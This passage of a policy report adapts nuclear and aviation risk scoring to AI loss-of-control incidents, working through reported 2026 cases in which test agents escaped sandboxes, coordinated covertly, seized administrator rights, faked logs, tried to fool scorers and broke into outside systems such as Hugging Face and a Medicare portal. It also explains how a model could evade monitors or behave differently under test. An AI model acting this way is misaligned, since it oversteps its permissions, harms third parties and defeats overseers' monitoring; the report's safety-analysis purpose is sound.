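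4. Consider raising it by one level if the event involved a common-cause failure, inadequate procedures or a poor safety culture. The rating cannot go above the highest value in its column.

| Layers remaining | Worst outcome at level 5 to 7 | Worst outcome at level 3 or 4 | Worst outcome at level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
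| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment through a misconfigured connection, and the worst outcome would have been as serious as a level 5 nuclear accident. If a monitor and a tested shutdown procedure remained, the event rates level 2. The rating could rise to 3 if staff had ignored earlier warnings about the connection, a kind of carelessness that precursor scores leave out.

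Operating reactors have a different procedure, which uses the same two kinds of event as the precursor program. The rater asks whether an initiating event happened, how often such an event is expected, and how much of the necessary safety equipment was available. If the equipment could not have done its job, the rating is at least 3 if an initiating event occurred, and between 1 and 3 if none did, depending on how likely one was.

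Airlines have a quicker method called event risk classification, which an industry working group known as ARMS published in 2010. A safety officer answers two questions about each event:

- If it had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
- How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident?

Each question has four possible answers. The outcomes range from no injury or damage to a catastrophic accident, and the remaining barriers range from effective to not effective. A grid turns the two answers into a score between 1 and 2,500. A near collision would score 2,500 if only luck prevented the crash, but 50 if effective barriers were still in place. The airline uses the score to decide which events to investigate first.

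The airline method scores an event by the most credible accident it could have led to, whereas the INES procedure uses the worst. If every barrier around a very capable model failed, the worst outcome could almost always be a catastrophe, so most AI incidents would fall in the left column of the INES table. The airline method would separate them better. But airline safety officers know from past accidents how near collisions can end, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents that escape.

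Neither method needs failure rates, and outsiders can follow how a rater reached the result. But counting barriers treats a monitor that catches 95 percent of violations the same as one that catches 20 percent. A developer could partly fix this by counting a barrier only if it passed its latest test with the current model.

### Warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) takes a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats and applies it to AI. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. Observations of these indicators determine the warning level.

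| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
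| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, with harm at scale |

The paper does not say what the current level is, but it states that all seven indicators have appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, which seems to rule out levels 0 and 1.

Most of these criteria describe the general situation rather than a single event, so the levels would help a government decide how worried to be but wouldn't be much use for sorting reports. The criteria also focus more on how models behave than on which barriers held. An agent that deceives its operator counts as the same indicator whether there are four working barriers or none.

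The levels don't adjust for how much people use AI, either. If companies ran ten times as many agents and each misbehaved half as often, incidents would still rise fivefold. That might justify a higher warning level, since the public would face more incidents, but it wouldn't mean the models had become less safe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that the systems involved may already be in wide use by level 4, so a government that waited for that level would be acting late.

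### Dependence between barriers

A count of remaining barriers is only meaningful if the barriers can fail separately. Suppose three remain, and each fails one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻³

Under the beta-factor model, with a fraction β of failures due to a shared cause and a failure probability Q for each barrier, the result is:

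P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³

The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth barrier that is just as reliable and shares the same cause.

| β | Three barriers all fail | Four barriers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 0.5 | 5.01% | 5.00% |

With β at 0.1, the three barriers are about ten times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent, and with β at 0.5, about 50 times as likely. Adding a fourth barrier makes a tenfold difference when the barriers are independent and almost none otherwise, so a developer with dependent barriers would do better to replace one with something that fails for different reasons than to add another.

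β is probably higher for AI than the 2 to 20 percent that Ayoub and colleagues used for reactors. Two pumps may fail together because they share a bad lubricant, but an AI model can deliberately work around several barriers. If it intends to break a rule, the first barrier, its trained behavior, has already failed. The same model can then leave its plan out of the reasoning that a monitor reads, look for an open network connection, and write a misleading explanation for the human reviewer. Jackson and colleagues note that these skills tend to improve together, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Most current risk models still assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified.

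The dependence can also stay hidden if people test the barriers one at a time. Suppose a model actively tries to evade its barriers in 10 percent of the cases where it breaks a rule, and each barrier then fails 55 percent of the time. In the other 90 percent it breaks the rule carelessly, and each barrier fails 5 percent of the time. The average failure rate of each barrier is

0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1

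This is one in ten, as before. But the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.017

This is 17 times the figure for independent barriers, even though the barriers are independent within each kind of case. If the model recognizes tests and never tries to evade anything during them, the testers will see each barrier fail 5 percent of the time. They will calculate a joint failure rate of 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, when the true rate is about one in 60.

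Running many copies of the model creates another kind of dependence. Suppose 1,000 agents each have one chance in 1,000 of getting past every barrier. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the agents are identical and meet identical conditions, they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance that any agent succeeds stays at one in 1,000, but if one succeeds, all 1,000 do. Real agents are somewhere in between, because they share the same weights but have different tasks and permissions. They may also pass information to each other, so that one agent's discovery helps the rest. If the monitor runs on another copy of the same model, it may have the same blind spots as the agents or withhold reports of their misbehavior.

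Developers can learn something about dependence by testing the barriers together. In 300 realistic attempts to get past all three, independent barriers would all fail about 0.3 times on average, compared with about three times for a β of 0.1 and 15 for a β of 0.5. A test of this size would usually reveal very strong dependence, though it could not measure a small β precisely. It would have to include attempts by a capable model instructed to evade the barriers, because planted violations don't adapt to the barriers. The result still might not match what the model would do on its own.

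A practical way to count barriers is to group those that one cause could defeat and count each group once. Similarly, under the INES rules, several alarms can count as a single layer if they all rely on the same operator's response. Trained behavior, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and an automated reviewer built on the same model should probably count as one layer. An unplugged network cable is a separate layer because the model cannot plug it in, however well it reasons.

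### Measuring exposure

The NRC multiplies the added risk from a broken part by how long the part stayed broken. Calendar time works for reactors because a plant at full power does roughly the same thing every day. But a monitor that is down for nine days misses far less at a company running 40 agent tasks than at one running 40,000, so an AI score needs some measure of how much the agents did.

The best measure depends on the barrier. For a monitor, the number of actions or tasks it missed is a reasonable measure. For agents that work unattended, agent-hours may be better, because a longer run gives an agent more time to depart from its instructions. For configuration errors, the number of separate deployments matters more, since a thousand tasks in one wrongly configured environment repeat the same mistake. Aviation also uses more than one measure. Wisakanto and colleagues cite a standard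 that limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, but accident statistics often use departures instead of hours, because takeoffs and landings are more dangerous than cruising.

Suppose the monitor at the second company is one of three barriers, each of which fails one time in ten, and a software update disables it for nine days without affecting the other two. Suppose also that agents try to exceed their permissions once in 10,000 tasks. In 40,000 tasks, they make four attempts. The expected number of attempts that get past every barrier is:

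attempts × P(all remaining barriers fail)

| β | With the monitor | Without the monitor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The last column is the nearest equivalent to ΔCDP, the NRC's measure for degraded conditions. It gets smaller as the barriers become more dependent, because the monitor was adding less protection in the first place. A company with highly dependent barriers would therefore receive a low score for losing one, although it was about 50 times as exposed as a company with independent barriers before anything broke. For AI, a score for a degraded condition should include the total as well as the increase. (For reactors, the total is less of a problem because the NRC already has an estimate of each plant's normal core damage frequency.)

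The least certain number in this calculation is how often agents try to exceed their permissions. Developers can count only the attempts they detect, which leaves out any that got past every safeguard. They can also lower the measured rate by running more harmless tasks, without making any agent safer. Rates are therefore more useful within one type of work, such as writing code with access to a company's servers, than across all of a company's work.

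### Scores and new models

An incident with one AI model may be weak evidence about the next model. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a new assessment after a major model update, after someone discovers a new way to exploit the system, and at regular intervals. Most participants in the 2026 workshop also thought that assessments should be updated after significant changes, not only on a fixed schedule.

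If the original score gave an agent one chance in 100 of getting past the remaining barriers in March, that is still the best estimate for March after a new model arrives in June. But it can't be used to predict what the new model will do. The failure rates of barriers that depend on the model, such as a monitor that reads its reasoning, are also out of date. The results of a timed shutdown drill or an inspection of network connections can stay valid for longer, though a faster model might do more damage in the time that a shutdown takes.

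An unrepaired condition needs a new score as soon as the model changes. The old model may have ignored a stray password for months, while its successor may find it on the first day and identify what it opens. Keeping the old score would then understate a problem that had become serious.

Replacing models often also limits how much a developer can learn from its own record. If a model stays in use for six months and has two reportable events, those two events are all the data anyone will ever have on that combination of model and barriers. Pooling reports from several companies would help with barriers that work similarly everywhere, but less with a model's tendency to break rules, which depends on how each company trained it.

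### Whether to use numbers at all

Carlucci and colleagues saw no basis for numerical estimates of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues note that when data are this sparse, small changes in the assumptions can change the result a great deal, so a precise number reflects the analyst's assumptions more than the risk. Publishing a figure of 0.3 percent would also encourage people to compare it with another company's 0.4 percent, although neither analyst could defend the difference.

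Wisakanto and colleagues think that rough numbers are still better than words. Two people can agree that an accident is "plausible" while one means a 1 in 10 chance and the other means 1 in 10,000. Assigning a probability band to each step shows where they disagree and which evidence would settle it. Waiting for good data can also mean ignoring a risk until it has caused harm, because the data may come only from that harm.

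A rank from 0 to 3 avoids false precision, and people can agree on a ranking even when they disagree about the numbers behind it. Jackson and colleagues give the example of two risk models that estimate very different annual damage but rank three safety measures in the same order. That order may be all someone needs to decide which measure to pay for first.

Ranks also contain assumptions, but these are harder to see. Suppose one incident left three barriers standing, each of which fails one time in ten, and another left a single barrier that fails one time in 50. A barrier count rates the second incident as more serious. That ranking is correct if the three barriers fail independently, because the chances of complete failure are then 0.1 percent and 2 percent. But if β, the share of a barrier's failures that also disable the others, is 0.5, the first incident's chance rises to 5 percent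 and the order reverses. The two chances are equal when β is about 0.2, so someone who uses only the barrier count has in effect assumed that β is lower than that, probably without considering it.

Ranks also can't be added. Ten events at level 1 may together be worse or better than one event at level 3, and the scale doesn't show which. An authority that wants to know whether risk is rising across an industry will therefore eventually need numerical estimates of risk, even if they are only accurate to within a factor of ten.

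The right choice depends on what the score is for. An authority with 200 reports and ten investigators needs a rough ranking, and counting barriers, with dependent ones grouped together, should be good enough. If a score above some threshold would force a company to stop using a model, a ranking is too crude, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that such decisions may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. The analyst should then assume that the barriers are strongly dependent unless testing them together shows otherwise.

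For most events, it is probably best to publish a rank and keep a record of the calculation behind it: the barriers that remained, how the analyst grouped them, the exposure, the model version, and the range of results for β between 0 and 0.5. If the rank changes within that range, a second analyst should review the event before anyone decides it can wait.

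## Worked example: scoring the AI agent incidents of 2026

Two AI developers disclosed in July 2026 that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An analyst can score this attack as an initiating event because stopping it depended on any remaining barriers. Anthropic's models got out through an internet connection that should have been closed, so the analyst can score the open connection as a degraded condition. Nobody has measured the failure rates needed for either score, so the calculations use assumed ranges.

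### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives these dates:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on the package service |
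| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an internal team notices some of this around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The service crashes, and responders discover the takeover and rebuild the service |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents are back on the internet within about a day |
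| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the attack to its own agents |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Around 700 joined the attack. The three investigators, from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took under 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator control of several groups of servers.

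Many of the agents had been attempting tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and that goal affects how likely they were to try anything worse.

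### Barriers that failed, held or were switched off

| Barrier | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | About 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned tasks | Failed |
| Limits on access | Agents gave themselves administrator rights | Failed |
| Isolation | Agents reached the internet and one another | Failed |
| Monitoring | Two alerts came before the attack, but OpenAI reports none during it | Failed |
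| Human review | Staff let the test continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July | Failed |
| Protection of model weights | OpenAI describes no attempt to copy the weights | Apparently not called on |
| Shutdown and recovery | OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours of the 19 July alert | Held |

In early July, the responders repaired the package service and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. But the incident response leaders did not realize how important it was that the agents were communicating. The NRC's first account of the 1977 event at Davis-Besse had a similar gap.

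OpenAI had also removed several barriers for the test: the filters that block dangerous cyber tasks in its products, the products' standing instructions, and the second model that reviews risky actions. The filters would have interfered with measuring what the models could do, but it is less clear that the test required removing the instructions that told the agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its products' instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task.

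The evidence on the monitoring records is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully faked some of their recorded commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors see.

### An event tree for the attack

The tree needs an end state that people could recognize. Suppose loss of control means that at least one agent is still running or still controls somebody's computer a week after people start trying to stop the agents. This is a narrow version of the definition by Carlucci and colleagues.

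As in an NRC analysis, each barrier that failed is given a failure probability of 1. Three questions remain. Could the agents have kept running without OpenAI's tests, for example on a stolen copy of the model? Would anyone have noticed the attack within a week? Could people then have stopped the agents?

```
Agents break into Hugging Face
|
+-- They depend on OpenAI's tests to run (0.99) --> control kept
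|
+-- They can run elsewhere (0.01)
    |
    +-- Somebody notices within a week (0.7)
    |   +-- People stop them (0.9) ---------> control kept
    |   +-- People fail to stop them (0.1) -> LOSS OF CONTROL  0.0007
    |
    +-- Nobody notices within a week (0.3)
        +-- People stop them later (0.5) ---> control kept
        +-- People fail to stop them (0.5) -> LOSS OF CONTROL  0.0015
```

The actual event followed the top branch. Adding the two paths to loss of control gives the score:

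0.01 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.0022

This is about one in 450. The score falls to about one in 26,000 if every assumption is at the low end of its range, and rises to about one in 14 if every assumption is at the high end. The last column of the table shows how much the score changes when only that row's assumption varies.

| Assumed probability | Low | Middle | High | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
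| Agents can run elsewhere | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0002 to 0.022 |
| Nobody notices within a week | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0014 to 0.0038 |
| People fail to stop them after noticing early | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0016 to 0.0036 |
| People fail to stop them after noticing late | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0013 to 0.0034 |

Varying the first assumption across its range changes the score by a factor of 100, while varying any of the others changes it by a factor of three at most. The first range is the widest because the evidence is mixed. The agents were persistent and good at getting credentials, but a copy of the model running elsewhere would not obviously have helped them pass a test. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

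The other ranges rest on a little more evidence. Hugging Face had noticed the attack by 16 July, five days after it began. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach about its own incidents had noticed nothing, although those attacks were much smaller. As for stopping the agents, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack. Six days later it shut down another version it had since found. A developer that can overlook a version on its own computers would probably have more trouble finding one elsewhere.

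The tree also assumes that OpenAI can always switch off its own machines. On 19 July, in a separate part of the incident, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's server clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Even a one in 1,000 chance that such agents could have prevented a shutdown would raise the middle score by almost half.

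### Counting the remaining barriers

The INES procedure requires much less guesswork. If the worst outcome belongs in the highest column of the INES table, the rating depends on how many independent layers were left. There were at most three (Hugging Face's own detection, the protection of the weights, and OpenAI's ability to shut the agents down), which gives level 1.

The last two layers both depended on OpenAI's infrastructure. Counting them as one leaves two layers and gives level 2. A stricter analyst might also leave out Hugging Face's detection, because noticing an attack doesn't stop it, and arrive at level 3. The mishandled alerts also justify raising the rating by one level. The final rating is therefore 2 or 3, and 3 is the highest the procedure allows.

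That count would be enough for an authority sorting reports to decide to investigate the event early. But it doesn't show the main uncertainty, because it gives full credit to the protection of the weights, which the agents apparently never tested. That barrier is the main reason the event tree's estimates differ, from one in 26,000 to one in 14.

Neither method gives credit for the attack ending by itself. Wijk and colleagues say it wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they don't know why so many ended then. A longer time limit on the tests might have given the agents several more days.

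### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the models broke into real systems at three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

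In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. A third, internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

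The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. The connection was therefore open for at least 84 days if the first breach came on 30 April, and at least 113 if it came on 1 April. With three breaches in roughly 100 days, a score similar to ΔCDP would be:

breaches per day × days exposed × P(loss of control, given a breach)

If the connection had been closed, the breach rate would presumably have been near zero, so there is nothing to subtract. For the last factor, suppose one in 10,000, with a range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. This is lower than the middle score for Hugging Face because Anthropic ran the tests on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. The result is:

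0.03 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.0003

This is about one in 3,300, with a range of one in 33,000 to one in 330. If Anthropic had checked the connection every month and closed it at the first check, the exposure would have lasted at most 30 days and the score would have been at most 0.00009.

Three breaches are too few to establish a rate, since they are statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same period. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the 141,006 runs used the misconfigured machines. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs that had an open connection could be much higher.

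Counting all six runs instead of three incidents would double the score, because each repeated breach is another opportunity for something worse. That probably exaggerates the risk, since four of the runs repeated one mistake at one company.

They are also evidence about the remaining barriers. In all four of those runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the company was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. If an analyst had assumed that the model would stop half the time, four failures in a row would have had only a one in 16 chance of happening. The analyst should therefore raise the assumed chance that this barrier fails. This may not apply to other models, because the internal model did stop when it realized that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

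Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as intended. That seems fair for two of the three models, which acted on a false belief they had been given reason to hold. But the score depends on what could have happened with the connection open, so diagnosing the cause correctly doesn't lower it.

### Occurrence, discovery and notification

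A third case is mainly about delay. In June, an OpenAI model in training and evaluation was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in an Australian state when it found a way into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

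The table measures each delay from the previous step, except in the last column, which counts from discovery.

| Incident | First breach | Developer discovered it | Affected organization told | Public account from developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July (8–9 days) | 20 July (within about a day) | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August (38 days) |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23 July (at least 84 days) | 27 July (4 days) | 30 July (7 days) |
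| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 28 September (47 days) |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days for Medicare because it counts from 18 June, the date of the breach in American time. By Australian time, OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach.

All three public accounts appeared within the 60 days that the NRC allows for a written report. The early notices compare much worse with its eight-hour limit for telephone calls, though the comparison is imperfect because they went to the affected organizations rather than to a regulator. OpenAI might have notified Hugging Face within eight hours, if the count starts when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Anthropic took four days, and the Medicare notice took four weeks.

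OpenAI said it had spent those weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The NRC's 2024 guidance allows a similar justification for ambiguous findings. But the portal's owner could have used that time to protect it. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September.

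The first message was also partly wrong. It said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. OpenAI had changed its account by 28 September, when it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, but not individual patient records. OpenAI's statement covered websites at four agencies, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth government site. A nuclear plant would have to report new findings like these immediately.

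The most useful report for Hugging Face would have been about an earlier event. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that something had gained administrator control of the package service. An eight-hour rule would have required them to call an authority by early on 6 July, five days before the break-in. Even under the sample trigger's 72-hour limit, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in.

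### What the scores add

OpenAI's report and the outside investigation describe the agents' actions in far more detail than an LER describes a pump. But neither was meant to estimate how close the event came to loss of control. Based on the event tree, such an estimate would narrow most if we knew whether the agents could have obtained a way to run elsewhere and would have used it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations to cover part of this by asking, among other things, whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in different circumstances.

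A tree can also help a developer choose between repairs. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that monitoring stopped eight such attacks in ten, the middle score would fall from 0.0022 to 0.0004. If instead the chance that nobody notices within a week fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the score would fall only to 0.0014. The 0.0004 figure relies on OpenAI's judgment of how a monitor would have handled an attack the company had already studied, so a test with unfamiliar attacks would be better evidence.

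The two cases also show what a developer would have to record for a score to be meaningful. Anthropic would have to record the date the connection opened and the number of runs that could use it. OpenAI would have to record, among other things, why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so the public explanation of that decision comes from OpenAI.

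A score on 5 July might not have prevented the attack. An analyst could then have counted three remaining layers: monitoring with a human response, protection of the weights, and shutdown. The analyst would have rated the event level 1, or level 2 if the earlier warnings were used to raise the rating. To rate it higher, the analyst would have had to recognize that agents in separate tests were working together and that the next group might do the same on the rebuilt service.

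## Who reports, who scores and who acts

In July 2026, OpenAI's own staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI's staff also judged how serious this was and resumed the tests. After a comparable failure at a nuclear plant, the plant reports the event, analysts in the NRC's research office score it, and inspectors and other plants act on the result. Several institutions make this division of work possible, and AI has only partial versions of them.

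### Why nuclear plants report

A reporting rule works only if hiding a fault is riskier than reporting it. The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's license, and a plant that can't run earns nothing. Knowingly giving the agency false information is a federal crime. In January 2006, the US Justice Department announced that FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary would pay $28 million over false statements its staff made to the NRC in 2001 while arguing that the Davis-Besse plant could safely keep running. Federal law also bars plant owners from punishing employees who raise safety concerns.

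Two resident inspectors work at each plant and can find problems that nobody reported, but the NRC is cutting inspections. The baseline inspection program, the minimum for every plant, recently took about 2,000 hours per site each year, according to *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction at 38 percent, counting changes from 2025, changes the commissioners approved in March 2026 and proposed cuts to security inspections.

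Weaver approved the cuts partly because the number of precursors had fallen since 2000. That decline may well be real, but it is risky to use the count to decide how much to inspect, because the count partly depends on what inspectors find.

The commissioners kept a regular inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, although their staff had wanted to hold it only in response to trouble. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the inspection will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. Davis-Besse is a good argument for keeping it, since workers at the plant saw rust for years and did not follow it up.

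AI developers face weaker versions of the same pressures. No US law requires a license to train or release a model. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects safety staff who report serious dangers, and New York can seek penalties for violations of its own law. But none of the three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, places an inspector inside a company. Illinois's annual audits will come closest, starting in 2028. Until then, a state would probably learn of a broken monitor only from the developer, an employee, or a victim who noticed the consequences.

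### Sharing experience in confidence

After Three Mile Island, US utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO sends teams to evaluate plants, monitors their data and shares lessons among them. Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

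INPO helps get lessons from one plant to the control rooms of others, which nobody did with the lesson of the stuck relief valve in 1977. After the accident, the NRC required each plant to screen events from the whole industry and pass the important lessons to its operators. Eisenhut, in *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program*, directed plants to INPO's program for this. Dircks (1981), in *Memorandum of Agreement with INPO and NSAC on a Cooperative Relationship*, told the commissioners that the NRC and two industry bodies had signed an agreement on collecting operating data. The three organizations agreed to develop a common base of data, and the NRC agreed to consult the industry bodies before seeking major changes to LERs.

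Plants are frank with INPO partly because it keeps their evaluations confidential. Even its annual meeting with the NRC includes a closed session for proprietary information, according to the notice for the *2026 Annual Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)/ U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* meeting. Critics have argued that the public should be able to read INPO's reports because INPO does part of the regulator's work. Their argument is reasonable, because the NRC has delegated some oversight of training to INPO and cites the industry's own safety culture when it cuts inspections.

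The utilities also had unusual reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and most did not compete for the same customers. INPO's advice saves money too, since recovering from even a simple reactor trip costs about $10 million. New reactor companies are less convinced, and only one of the nine in a federal pilot program had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026.

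The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the forum does not send teams to inspect them. AI companies also compete directly with each other, so they have more reason than the utilities did to keep an embarrassing failure private.

### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

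In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, rail, dams, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, healthcare and workplace safety. They found that reporting systems usually serve either learning or accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A regulator that fines people for what they report will soon receive fewer reports.

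Mandatory systems mostly cover serious harm and send reports to a regulator, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. The LER rule is unusual because it requires plants to tell the agency that can punish them about failures that harmed nobody. The rule probably works because inspectors might find the failures anyway.

Wei and Heim cite evidence that mandatory reporting can change behavior. When states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints of data breaches fell by about 13 percent in states that closed this loophole. AI laws could have similar loopholes, since a developer may interpret "deceptive techniques" narrowly.

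The most admired voluntary reporting system is in aviation. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines and removes the names. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. It runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later left.

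AI looks more like rail than aviation in this respect. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete hard, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost none of the labor unions that help run some of aviation's other programs. So a purely voluntary system for companies would probably receive few reports.

Other proposals combine the two kinds. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, plus an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The Future Society, a nonprofit, would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Under the Future Society's proposal, OpenAI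 probably would not have had to report the takeover on 5 July.

A better division would require companies to report degraded barriers and would give individual employees a separate, confidential channel run by a body that can't punish anyone. Employees could then report the problems their managers had decided were not reportable.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company with a record of reporting and fixing problems can show that it acted reasonably. But a report of a problem the company had not fixed would help the plaintiff. A law could keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence.

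### Keeping the scoring independent

The precursor program is part of the NRC's research office, which is separate from licensing, and plant owners can comment on its drafts. Until 2024, the NRC sent them drafts only when the score was at least one in 10,000, but it now sends every precursor analysis. Owners have access to the NRC's risk model of their own plant, so they can rerun the calculation. If they don't reply within 30 days, the agency finalizes its draft.

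This lets the owner correct errors without giving it a veto. AI developers should have something similar, because an outsider reading agent logs could easily misunderstand how a sandbox works.

The program's independence has limits. The NRC's reactor licensing office sees the draft before the owner does and sends out the final version. The agency can also end the program, and in 2017 an internal review team recommended doing so and finding other programs to serve its purpose, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program and Operating Experience (OpE) Program*. The program survived, but a separately funded scoring office outside the regulator would be harder to close.

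The table shows which bodies could score AI events in late 2026. Raw logs are the full records of what agents did, rather than a developer's summary.

| Body | Access to raw logs | Power to compel access | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | None by default, since they receive short reports | Limited, though an attorney general could probably subpoena logs in an investigation | High |
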